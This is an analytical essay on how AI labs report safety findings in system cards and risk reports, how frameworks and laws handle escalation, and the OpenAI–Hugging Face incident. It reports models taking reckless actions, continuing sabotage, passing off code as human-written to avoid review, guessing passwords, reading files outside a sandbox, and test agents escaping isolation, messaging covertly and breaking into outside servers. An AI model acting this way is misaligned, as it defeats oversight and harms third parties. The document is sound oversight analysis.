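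Other evidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. Three months before *Columbia* flew, NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying an earlier loss of foam as an anomaly, and engineers asked for pictures during the flight. An auditor in 2005 could have found that QinetiQ had signed off Nimrod safety reports that its staff had not read. These were failures by the organisations' own standards at the time, and would have been even if both aircraft had landed safely.

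Hindsight also affects which cases get an inquiry. Investigators study the warnings that came before disasters, and seldom those that people acted on or ignored without harm. NASA's list had thousands of critical hazards, and the board wrote at length about foam because foam killed the crew. Inquiries can therefore show how a decisive warning gets lost, but not how often. To estimate *q*, a researcher would also need the cases in which the warning got through.

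## How long system cards have become and where they put serious findings

A lab publishes a system card at about the same time as the model, so anyone can look at where the lab put its most worrying results before knowing whether they will matter. Accident investigators usually read a company's safety documents after they know what went wrong. Anthropic's cards are especially useful for studying where findings are placed, because they are long and the company reports a good deal that reflects badly on it.

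### What fills the pages

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, had about 120 pages. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had 245, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reached 319 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards, while Mythos goes only to vetted users. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, was about a third shorter than that one.

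| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 9, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
| Total pages | 319 | about 210 |
| Executive summary | 2 | 4 |
| Dangerous capabilities and overall risk | 54 | 45 |
| Harmful requests, user safety and attacks on agents | 29 | 31 |
| Alignment tests | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| General performance | 56 | 40 |

The chapters on dangerous capabilities fill 17 percent of the June card, slightly fewer pages than the results on coding, mathematics and other ordinary work. A reader can find these chapters in the contents list and, at two minutes a page, read them in under two hours. Results about weapons or hacking are therefore easier to find than the card's total length suggests. Results about misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or use methods its makers did not intend, were harder to find in June because Anthropic spread the misalignment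 tests over 119 pages.

The September card is shorter mainly because Anthropic cut that chapter to 49 pages. To explain why it considers misalignment risk low, Anthropic refers readers to its August Risk Report and discusses only what has changed since, so readers need both documents for the full argument. Other subjects got less space. The June card had a 14-page section on whether the model could tell it was being tested, but the September card has no section with that title and only touches on the subject elsewhere.

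Both cards also contain results that Anthropic no longer relies on. In June it reported scores on a set of automated research tasks that it had once used to rule out a model's ability to dramatically speed up AI research. Mythos 5 beat the level set for top human performance on all but one of the tasks, so they could no longer rule this out, and Anthropic kept them only to compare models. In September it reported a test of whether the model could design virus DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' screening. Anthropic had come to doubt that a high score meant the DNA would work and planned to drop the test, but included the result "for completeness". Unlike Good's ideal reasoner, real readers lose time on tests that can't change a decision.

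Readers also have more cards to read. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the twelve weeks from June 9 to September 1.

### Six findings and where Anthropic put them

Each card opens with an executive summary, which is probably the only part many people read. The table lists six serious findings from the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cards, with the page where Anthropic discusses each one.

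| Finding | Card and page | In the summary? | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a task | Fable 5, p. 52 | Yes | Left its risk rating unchanged |
| The model continues sabotage of research more often than earlier models | Fable 5, p. 53 | No | Left its risk rating unchanged |
| METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities | Fable 5, p. 51 | No | Judged METR's results consistent with its own |
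| The risk from misalignment is "low" rather than "very low" | Fable 5.1, p. 43 | Yes | Kept the higher rating from its August report |
| Outside testers caught incidents that Anthropic's own tests had not | Fable 5.1, p. 90 | In part | Added new measures to its automated tests |
| About half of the training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or left room for it | Fable 5.1, p. 102 | No | Removed them from later training runs |

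Anthropic disclosed the reckless actions and said in its June summary that, judging by the model's internal activations, the model recognised such actions as transgressive while taking them. The examples on page 53 include getting around restrictions, interpreting instructions permissively and making up information that could matter for security. In one case, several agents working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources.

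By August, Anthropic was dealing with more serious incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The permissive reading of instructions resembles the biased reasoning about simulated targets that Järviniemi and colleagues found in Mythos 5. The June summary disclosed the problem, but "reckless" covers everything from deleting the wrong file to attacking a stranger's server, so the summary gave readers little idea of how far the behaviour could go.

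One example of such behaviour is on page 40, in a chapter where a safety reviewer might not look for it. Anthropic describes Claude trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. It lists this among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. The list supports a reassuring conclusion about a different danger, namely that the model cannot yet automate AI research.

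#### Results that the June summary left out

The sabotage result came from outside testing by the UK's AISI. The testers gave Mythos 5 a record of a task in which an AI had already started to compromise research, then checked whether Mythos 5 would continue the sabotage. It did so more often than earlier models had. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, puts the increase at about sevenfold. Simula's researchers considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence suggested, with the bad result placed "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

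Anthropic was not very worried because the testers had written the first steps of the sabotage themselves. A model that continues someone else's sabotage may never start any, and Anthropic had seen similar results in earlier tests of this kind. This explanation is reasonable, and Simula overstates the result when it says the model was actively working against attempts to test it. Still, a sevenfold increase is large, and someone who read only the summary would have seen neither the result nor Anthropic's explanation.

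In the summary, Anthropic correctly says that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion, but leaves out how weakly the tests supported it. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still believed, partly because of extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

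#### The misalignment rating

The change in the misalignment rating is the easiest of the six findings to spot. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 card still described Fable 5's risk as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". The Fable 5.1 summary gives the change on its first page, along with the reason, which is that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. On page 43, Anthropic adds that it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

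The assessed risk of catastrophic harm went up one step, but Anthropic does not say there whether this changed anything about the release or what the company does differently at the higher rating.

A prominent rating can also be wrong. When Anthropic first published the Fable 5 card, the summary gave the misalignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, according to the changelog in its revised *System Card* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also told his readers in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that "very low" was the right label. A reader who compared the original June summary with the September one would have found "low" in both. Without Anthropic's phrase "low rather than very low" in September, they would not have known that the rating had risen.

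#### Faults in the testing itself

In one incident that outsiders caught, Fable 5.1 used a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment meant to contain it. This happened in one of thousands of trials. When the testing partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had already done the same thing. Anthropic considered the incident minor, and the model had not tried to hide what it did.

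The summary mentions that an outside partner observed this incident, but omits that outsiders also caught the more serious cybersecurity incidents and that Anthropic's own tests had not caught any of these incidents. The omission matters more than the incident because it affects how much weight readers should give the clean results in the rest of the card.

The faulty training environments are the most striking omission. During part of its training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks on simulated computers. Some of these computers opened on a login screen for which the model had no password, so it learned to guess common ones, such as "admin123". When Anthropic tested for password guessing elsewhere, all of its released models tried it in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20 percent of runs.

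Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment and found that about half rewarded hacking or offered an easy way to do it. Its earlier checks had missed this because the older models it used were too weak to find some of the loopholes, and because it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. The key findings at the start of the alignment chapter mention the password guessing but not that about half the environments were faulty, and the executive summary mentions neither.

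Anthropic responded to this finding by removing the environments from future training runs until it could improve them, so omitting the finding from a public summary evidently did not stop the people responsible for training from acting on it. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1, which had already trained in some of these environments.

The two summaries cover the model's behaviour better than they cover weaknesses in the testing. METR's uncertainty, the incidents caught by outsiders and the faulty environments all concern how well Anthropic can check its own models. Six findings are too few to establish a pattern, but regularly leaving out weaknesses in the testing would be a problem, because readers need to know about them to interpret everything else.

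### How readers cope

Mowshowitz writes long reviews of most of Anthropic's cards, so he is more patient than most readers. Even he skipped parts of the 319-page card and skimmed whatever had changed little since the previous three cards. He also used an AI model, Opus 4.8, to help him with the card, because Fable's safeguards prevented it from answering questions about its own card. By November, he had settled on a method, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as "I focus on what is new."

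That is a sensible way to read the ninth similar document in a year, but it makes gradual change hard to see. If ten models in a row each score 10 percent higher than the last on a dangerous task, no single card contains a surprise, yet after ten increases the score is 2.6 times where it began. Mowshowitz has the same worry about Anthropic's biology tests. The results rise a little each time, and he doubts that the tests would catch a sudden jump in real danger before it happened. He asked Anthropic to say what score would cross the next threshold. With that figure, a reader could ignore small changes and still notice when the total became serious.

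The same habit can hide an old problem that nobody has fixed. A reviewer who covered password guessing in September has little reason to cover it again in November if the rate is the same. Clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues similarly rejected most reminders they had already rejected once.

Long cards can also leave careful readers with opposite impressions. Simula concluded from the June card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Mowshowitz concluded from the same card that the model matched the best previous performance. Anthropic had tested resistance to these attacks in several settings, including coding, computer use and web browsing, and the conclusion depended on which results a reader considered most important. In the summary,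 Anthropic described the model as broadly comparable with its predecessors and highlighted a record result on one outside benchmark.

Anthropic made a similar choice in September. The summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. However, page 86 shows that a new, stronger automated attacker defeated Fable 5.1 in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, even with an extra layer of protection switched on. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on the same 40, which Anthropic considers much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. About 13 percent of all attempts succeeded, a lower rate than against any other model in the comparison. The summary's favourable tone is therefore defensible, but a company planning to let the model work unsupervised on its code would want to know about the 36 defeats.

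No one seems to have measured how ordinary readers use these documents. Mowshowitz and the Simula researchers chose to read them closely, so other readers probably skip at least as much as they did.

### The case for long cards

Outsiders can only object to what a lab publishes. A passage in the June card described a safeguard that would make Fable 5 less helpful to people building advanced AI models, without telling them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03 percent of queries. The summary gave only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects, but a reader on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage in the thread *System Card* within an hour of the card appearing there. After an angry public reaction, Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users within 48 hours.

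Mowshowitz complained that the disclosure was "buried inside the model card", but the card still led to a new decision two days later. This is good evidence that long documents can be useful even when few people read them in full, because one person who finds an important paragraph can tell everyone else.

It may not work as well for other findings. The hidden safeguard annoyed paying customers, many of whom knew enough about AI to understand it immediately. A higher rate of sabotage in an artificial test doesn't directly affect customers, and it takes some effort to interpret.

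Detail also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. While preparing the June card, Anthropic discovered that scores on one of its research tasks had depended on which type of processor each run used. It reran the test for ten models and printed the old and new scores side by side where both existed. The score for Claude Mythos Preview rose by 43 percent. Anthropic also disclosed that it had misprinted an earlier model's score as 16.53 instead of 22.33. The September card includes a correction from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, which found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model think before answering. If Anthropic had published only a verdict for each danger, outsiders could not have known that any of these numbers had changed.

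Much of a card's value is as a reference work. A biosecurity specialist can read only the 16 pages on chemical and biological tests in the September card, and a researcher can compare one measure across several models. Length is not much of a problem for these readers, but it is for an executive, who has to decide whether to approve the whole model and needs to know which pages could change that decision.

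Publishing too little is worse for outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring some weeks before it published even a short model card. Labs that publish less give critics less to find, so counting the embarrassing passages in each company's cards would count against the most open one. Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors' models and about whether test answers had leaked into the training data. It also found similar declines in safety in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

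A longer system card does not always give outsiders more to check. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depended on internal software, private methods or large amounts of computing power. A longer description of such a test may help readers understand it, but they still cannot check the score themselves.

None of these arguments requires a weak summary. Anthropic could have kept all 319 pages and still put METR's caveat and the sabotage result at the front. The Fable 5.1 summary is twice as long as its predecessor's and includes some unflattering material, such as a decline in honesty under pressure and rare cases of the model inventing user permission. It also devotes a full paragraph to benchmark records.

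### What a card cannot show about the decision

A published card is poor evidence about *q*, the chance that a decisive result changes a lab's decision, because the people who approve a release may have read something different. They may have read a two-page memo that began with the worst result, or seen a slide with a green tick for every test, and the lab could have published the same 319-page card either way. The case of the faulty training environments shows that a finding can be missing from the public summary and still reach someone with the power to act on it.

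Some evidence is not public. For its work on Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. It also used a source it said it could not disclose, and that source made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Outside readers can't tell how much METR's conclusion depended on it.

Anthropic has published one unusual check on what its cards leave out. It gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the September alignment chapter with staff discussions. The model's report described the draft as accurate and unusually candid, but questioned what Anthropic had chosen to include. Staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations of worrying behaviour, which the draft did not describe individually. The draft's list of blind spots also omitted some that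 staff knew about, including limited testing for certain rare but serious behaviours.

Anthropic published these criticisms and replied to them. It said it needed permission from its testing partners to describe the two other observations, and that it found neither as concerning as the sandbox incident. It also argued that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure well.

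An AI model reviewing its own maker is not an independent auditor, and outsiders can't see the messages it read. The review still gives them some idea of the gap between the public document and the internal discussion. But Anthropic asked the model to compare the card with what staff had discussed, not with the material executives had when they approved the release.

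## What safety frameworks and laws require after a warning

The executives who approve a release may never read the system card, so rules that require staff to tell them about a decisive finding, and require them to act on it, matter more than the card does. Labs write most of these rules themselves. The European Union, California and New York have added some legal duties, mainly for incidents that have already caused harm.

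### Five questions about three frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a trigger? | A judgement that a model, or the pace of research, meets a capability threshold | A judgement that a model meets the High or Critical threshold, informed by test scores | A score at the alert threshold, then a judgement that the model has reached a critical level |
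| Who must hear of it? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or a delegate | The Launch Review forum |
| By when? | Board and trust "promptly" after the executives approve a Risk Report | Before release, or during development at Critical | Before release |
| What if nobody decides? | Releases need approval, but other work can continue | No release without safeguards; at Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified them | No release at a critical level without a safety case |
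| Who can overrule? | The policy names nobody, though the board and trust must approve some decisions | The board | No counterpart to OpenAI's board committee |

Anthropic has one deadline measured in days. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed. A finding that nobody has classified therefore doesn't start the 30 days. At the invented lab, no such deadline would apply to the deeper study of the three server runs.

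Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in a few situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

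### Thresholds set below the danger

A lab that waits until a model is dangerous before preparing safeguards will be late. An early-warning threshold is therefore set below the danger level, by the amount the model's ability is likely to grow while staff prepare. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks danger, scores rise by 5 points a month and safeguards take three months to build. The lab needs to start building them when the model scores 45. If it tests only every two months, a model could pass 45 just after one test and gain about 10 points before the next, so the threshold should be 35.

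Those growth rates are hard to predict. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in computing power between its tests and the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation could justify such a precise number. A low threshold also produces more false alarms, which is presumably why Google lets its staff adjust its thresholds.

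One way for AI to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to double the pace at which AI capabilities would be expected to improve without it. In Anthropic's example, three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient together produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added in the private version of the report that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

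METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from its later findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

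Anthropic reached the same conclusion on November 10, though based on the models it expected to build, and announced it in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important one.

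Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more logging of its AI development, more security research, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its findings, but it does not automatically stop anything. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since the threshold did not require a pause, it is hard to say how much the warning contributed to it.

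### When a lab cannot rule out a danger

If a rule treats a model as over a threshold unless staff can show otherwise, a lab has reason to worry about having too little evidence. If a model fails a task in all of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it fails in all of 200 runs, the upper limit falls to 1.5 percent. Under such a rule, a lab that has done little testing has to be more careful, and reassuring results on other subjects don't help it.

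OpenAI applied this standard to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that tests over the previous few days showed significant advances in hacking and in writing software. It said these tests and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced 25 days later that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI thus disclosed the finding within days of the tests, without waiting for proof. A jump in ability this large is harder to overlook than three odd runs, so the case is little evidence of how the company handles less obvious results.

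The standard becomes less useful when labs can't rule out a dangerous capability in any new model, because every model then triggers it and executives can't tell from a trigger which ones to worry about. When Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, it stopped relying solely on that judgement and promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This means sabotage risk is assessed whether or not anyone raises a warning, but it also adds another document to review.

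### One result or an overall judgement

Under a tripwire rule, a lab acts if the score on any one test reaches that test's limit, however good the other results are. In an overall judgement, staff weigh all the results together, so good results can outweigh a bad one even if they are unrelated to the danger. In the earlier example, one finding was rated 9 for concern and three were rated 2. A tripwire set at 8 would make the lab act. A committee that mentally averaged the four ratings would get 3.75 and take no action, and each further minor finding would lower the average.

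The three labs mostly use test scores to trigger a review and judgement to decide its outcome. Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

Single tests are also too noisy to decide a release. Test environments break, graders make mistakes, and a model may do badly or well by chance. If 40 independent tests each flagged 5 percent of safe models, a rule that blocked release after any flag would block 87 percent of safe models.

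A lab can answer much of this objection by retesting any model that fails a gate and treating the second result as binding. If errors in the two tests are independent, a safe model fails both versions of a given gate only 0.25 percent of the time, so the 40 gates together stop about 10 percent of safe models. However, retesting also lowers a gate's detection rate for dangerous models from 90 percent to 81 percent. Running the retest in the same broken environment would remove most of the benefit, because both results would be wrong for the same reason.

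Labs can also use their judgement to change the threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" malicious groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, it reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said the change was meant to follow the real danger more closely, and it may well do that. But a company commits itself to little if it redefines a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic also revised the research threshold in April and July, and admits that this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

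### The people who receive a finding

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand information. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. On paper, this is the strongest check at any of the three labs, but it still depends on someone telling the committee about a reason to halt a release.

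At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who approves development and release decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. Staff can also report breaches to at least one executive outside the officer's reporting line. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, gets regular briefings and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet demanded one.

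Anthropic's board and trust normally see a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. They must approve it only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. But the executives have to send them the internal feedback along with the report, so an expert's objection can reach the board even if the drafters left it out. This is one of the few rules in any framework that could restore details cut from a finding.

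Google DeepMind has described two internal bodies, a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it set no deadline.

In early 2026, Anthropic gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This makes it a little easier to raise disagreements that are not obviously breaches, such as how to read the three runs. Anthropic also promises to investigate formal reports promptly, updates the board on them every quarter, and tells the board at once if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk.

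### What Risk Reports add to system cards

A system card describes one model or a few closely related models. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes the models as they were on a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that readers of system cards would not have known about. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify the risks and review what it got wrong in earlier reports.

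The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists limitations under a separate heading. This structure helps readers test the reasoning because someone with a worrying finding can see which claim it undermines, much as in a safety case with defeaters.

These reports cover the company's practices as well as its models, so they can reveal failures that testing a model would not. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of them were free to discuss any topic. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs, so no alert could reach a reviewer.

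Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but thought it more likely than before that similar gaps existed elsewhere. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

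The Next Web considered the gap in the filters the most serious matter in the report, but most coverage led with the misalignment rating. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the gap was in Section 4 of a 186-page document. He was glad to have the reports and found almost everything in them new, but, like system cards, they can put important findings where readers may miss them.

### How outsiders assess the frameworks

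Most outside ratings score risk management as a whole and barely cover escalation. In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, before several rewrites of the companies' frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that they work. An executive could therefore accept weak evidence without breaking a rule.

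METR's work on Anthropic's Risk Reports is the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can correct a finding. After reading the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR repeated this in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

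The terms of these reviews vary a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The evaluators had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public had to take them largely on trust.

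Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. The reviewer can publish criticism freely but must leave out confidential information. It is unclear whether the November determination triggers this requirement, because Anthropic based the determination on future models and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

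### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws place their fullest duties on large developers of frontier models.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
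|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | A public report by the time of release, and summaries of risks from internal use to the state, usually every three months | A published safety framework |
| Deadline after an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
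| Staff who speak up | No retaliation for telling authorities about systemic risks | No retaliation against safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | No protection of its own; general state labour law applies |
| Must serious findings come first? | No | No | No |

The European reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These duties begin after the incident has occurred. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

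The three server runs would not count as an incident under that definition, because nobody was hurt and the model was doing what the test asked. The invented lab would have to include at least a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment in the public report, but it could still describe the result as "limited ability". California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a true sentence was misleading because it appeared on page 41 instead of page 1.

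The EU's Code comes closer to requiring a useful summary. A company has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. A careful author would find it hard to describe those conditions without mentioning the findings that most threaten the conclusion. But the Code doesn't require companies to rank these findings, and the report goes to a regulator who may read it after the company has decided.

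California's rules for staff come closest to a legal duty to escalate warnings. Large developers must update the person who raised a concern every month and share such reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so they should cover a tester, but not necessarily an engineer who comes across the same result by accident. A quarterly report would also arrive too late for a release nine days away.

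Labs tend to keep these legal duties separate from their main frameworks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Staff with an alarming result may therefore have to check it against two sets of definitions, one written for the company's decisions and the other for regulators.

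In June 2026, Anthropic proposed further laws that would require developers to publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. That would produce more documents without changing what comes first in them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for laws on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). At the invented lab, an embedded evaluator could have read the tester's original two pages before anyone cut them to a line.

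## Cases at AI labs: warnings missed and warnings acted on

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models it was testing had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both companies had safety frameworks, but these mostly cover executives' decisions about training and release. The people who could have caught the break-ins early were on-call staff, researchers and anyone who happened to read the test logs. What they knew, and when, is some of the most direct evidence of how labs miss warnings. In several other cases, a warning changed a decision.

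### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran many AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work for hours without supervision. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. From May onwards, agents in training and testing repeatedly got online. They also left one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software, creating what OpenAI later called a message board.

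OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26, which gives these dates:

| Date | Who knew what | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents going online without permission | No response that OpenAI describes |
| June 27 | On-call staff investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the message board and probing the internal network | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
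| July 5 | Incident responders looked into an outage on the server and found signs of an administrator-level compromise | Took the server offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see what the agents' communication meant | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 servers | The tests continued |
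| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

By July 5, two groups of employees had seen the message board, one of them only eight days earlier. The leaders who handled the outage had not heard about it, or at least had not understood it. They took the compromise seriously and fixed the flaw they knew about. If they had known that agents had been getting online and sharing what they learned since May, they would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would find another way. The agents found one on July 8, the day after the tests resumed. It is impossible to say whether the leaders would have kept the tests off for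 longer with that knowledge.

The June 27 alert may have looked less alarming than it does now because it came from a hacking test. Agents in such a test are supposed to probe computers, so the test was a true and reassuring explanation for the alert. OpenAI has since observed that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it harder for on-call staff to know who should handle it.

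This decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, but that doesn't entirely excuse it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and the responders had found them communicating. That already broke the test's rules on June 27, regardless of what happened in July. The company seems unsure how much blame to accept. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and named weaknesses in how it escalated early signs as a contributing cause.

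Neither document says how many alerts on-call staff handled in June or what share were false, so outsiders can't tell whether alarm fatigue played a part. The decision would look much like the cry-wolf experiments if staff had closed 200 harmless alerts about cybersecurity tests that month, but not if they had seen only three. OpenAI does describe staff opening the alert, correctly working out where it came from and deciding that it could wait.

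OpenAI also monitored these tests too little. It already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests involved in the incident. The company estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of past runs when it already knew what the agents had done. The page would also have gone to a team that had already received one alert about the same agents and let the test continue.

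#### The emails to executives

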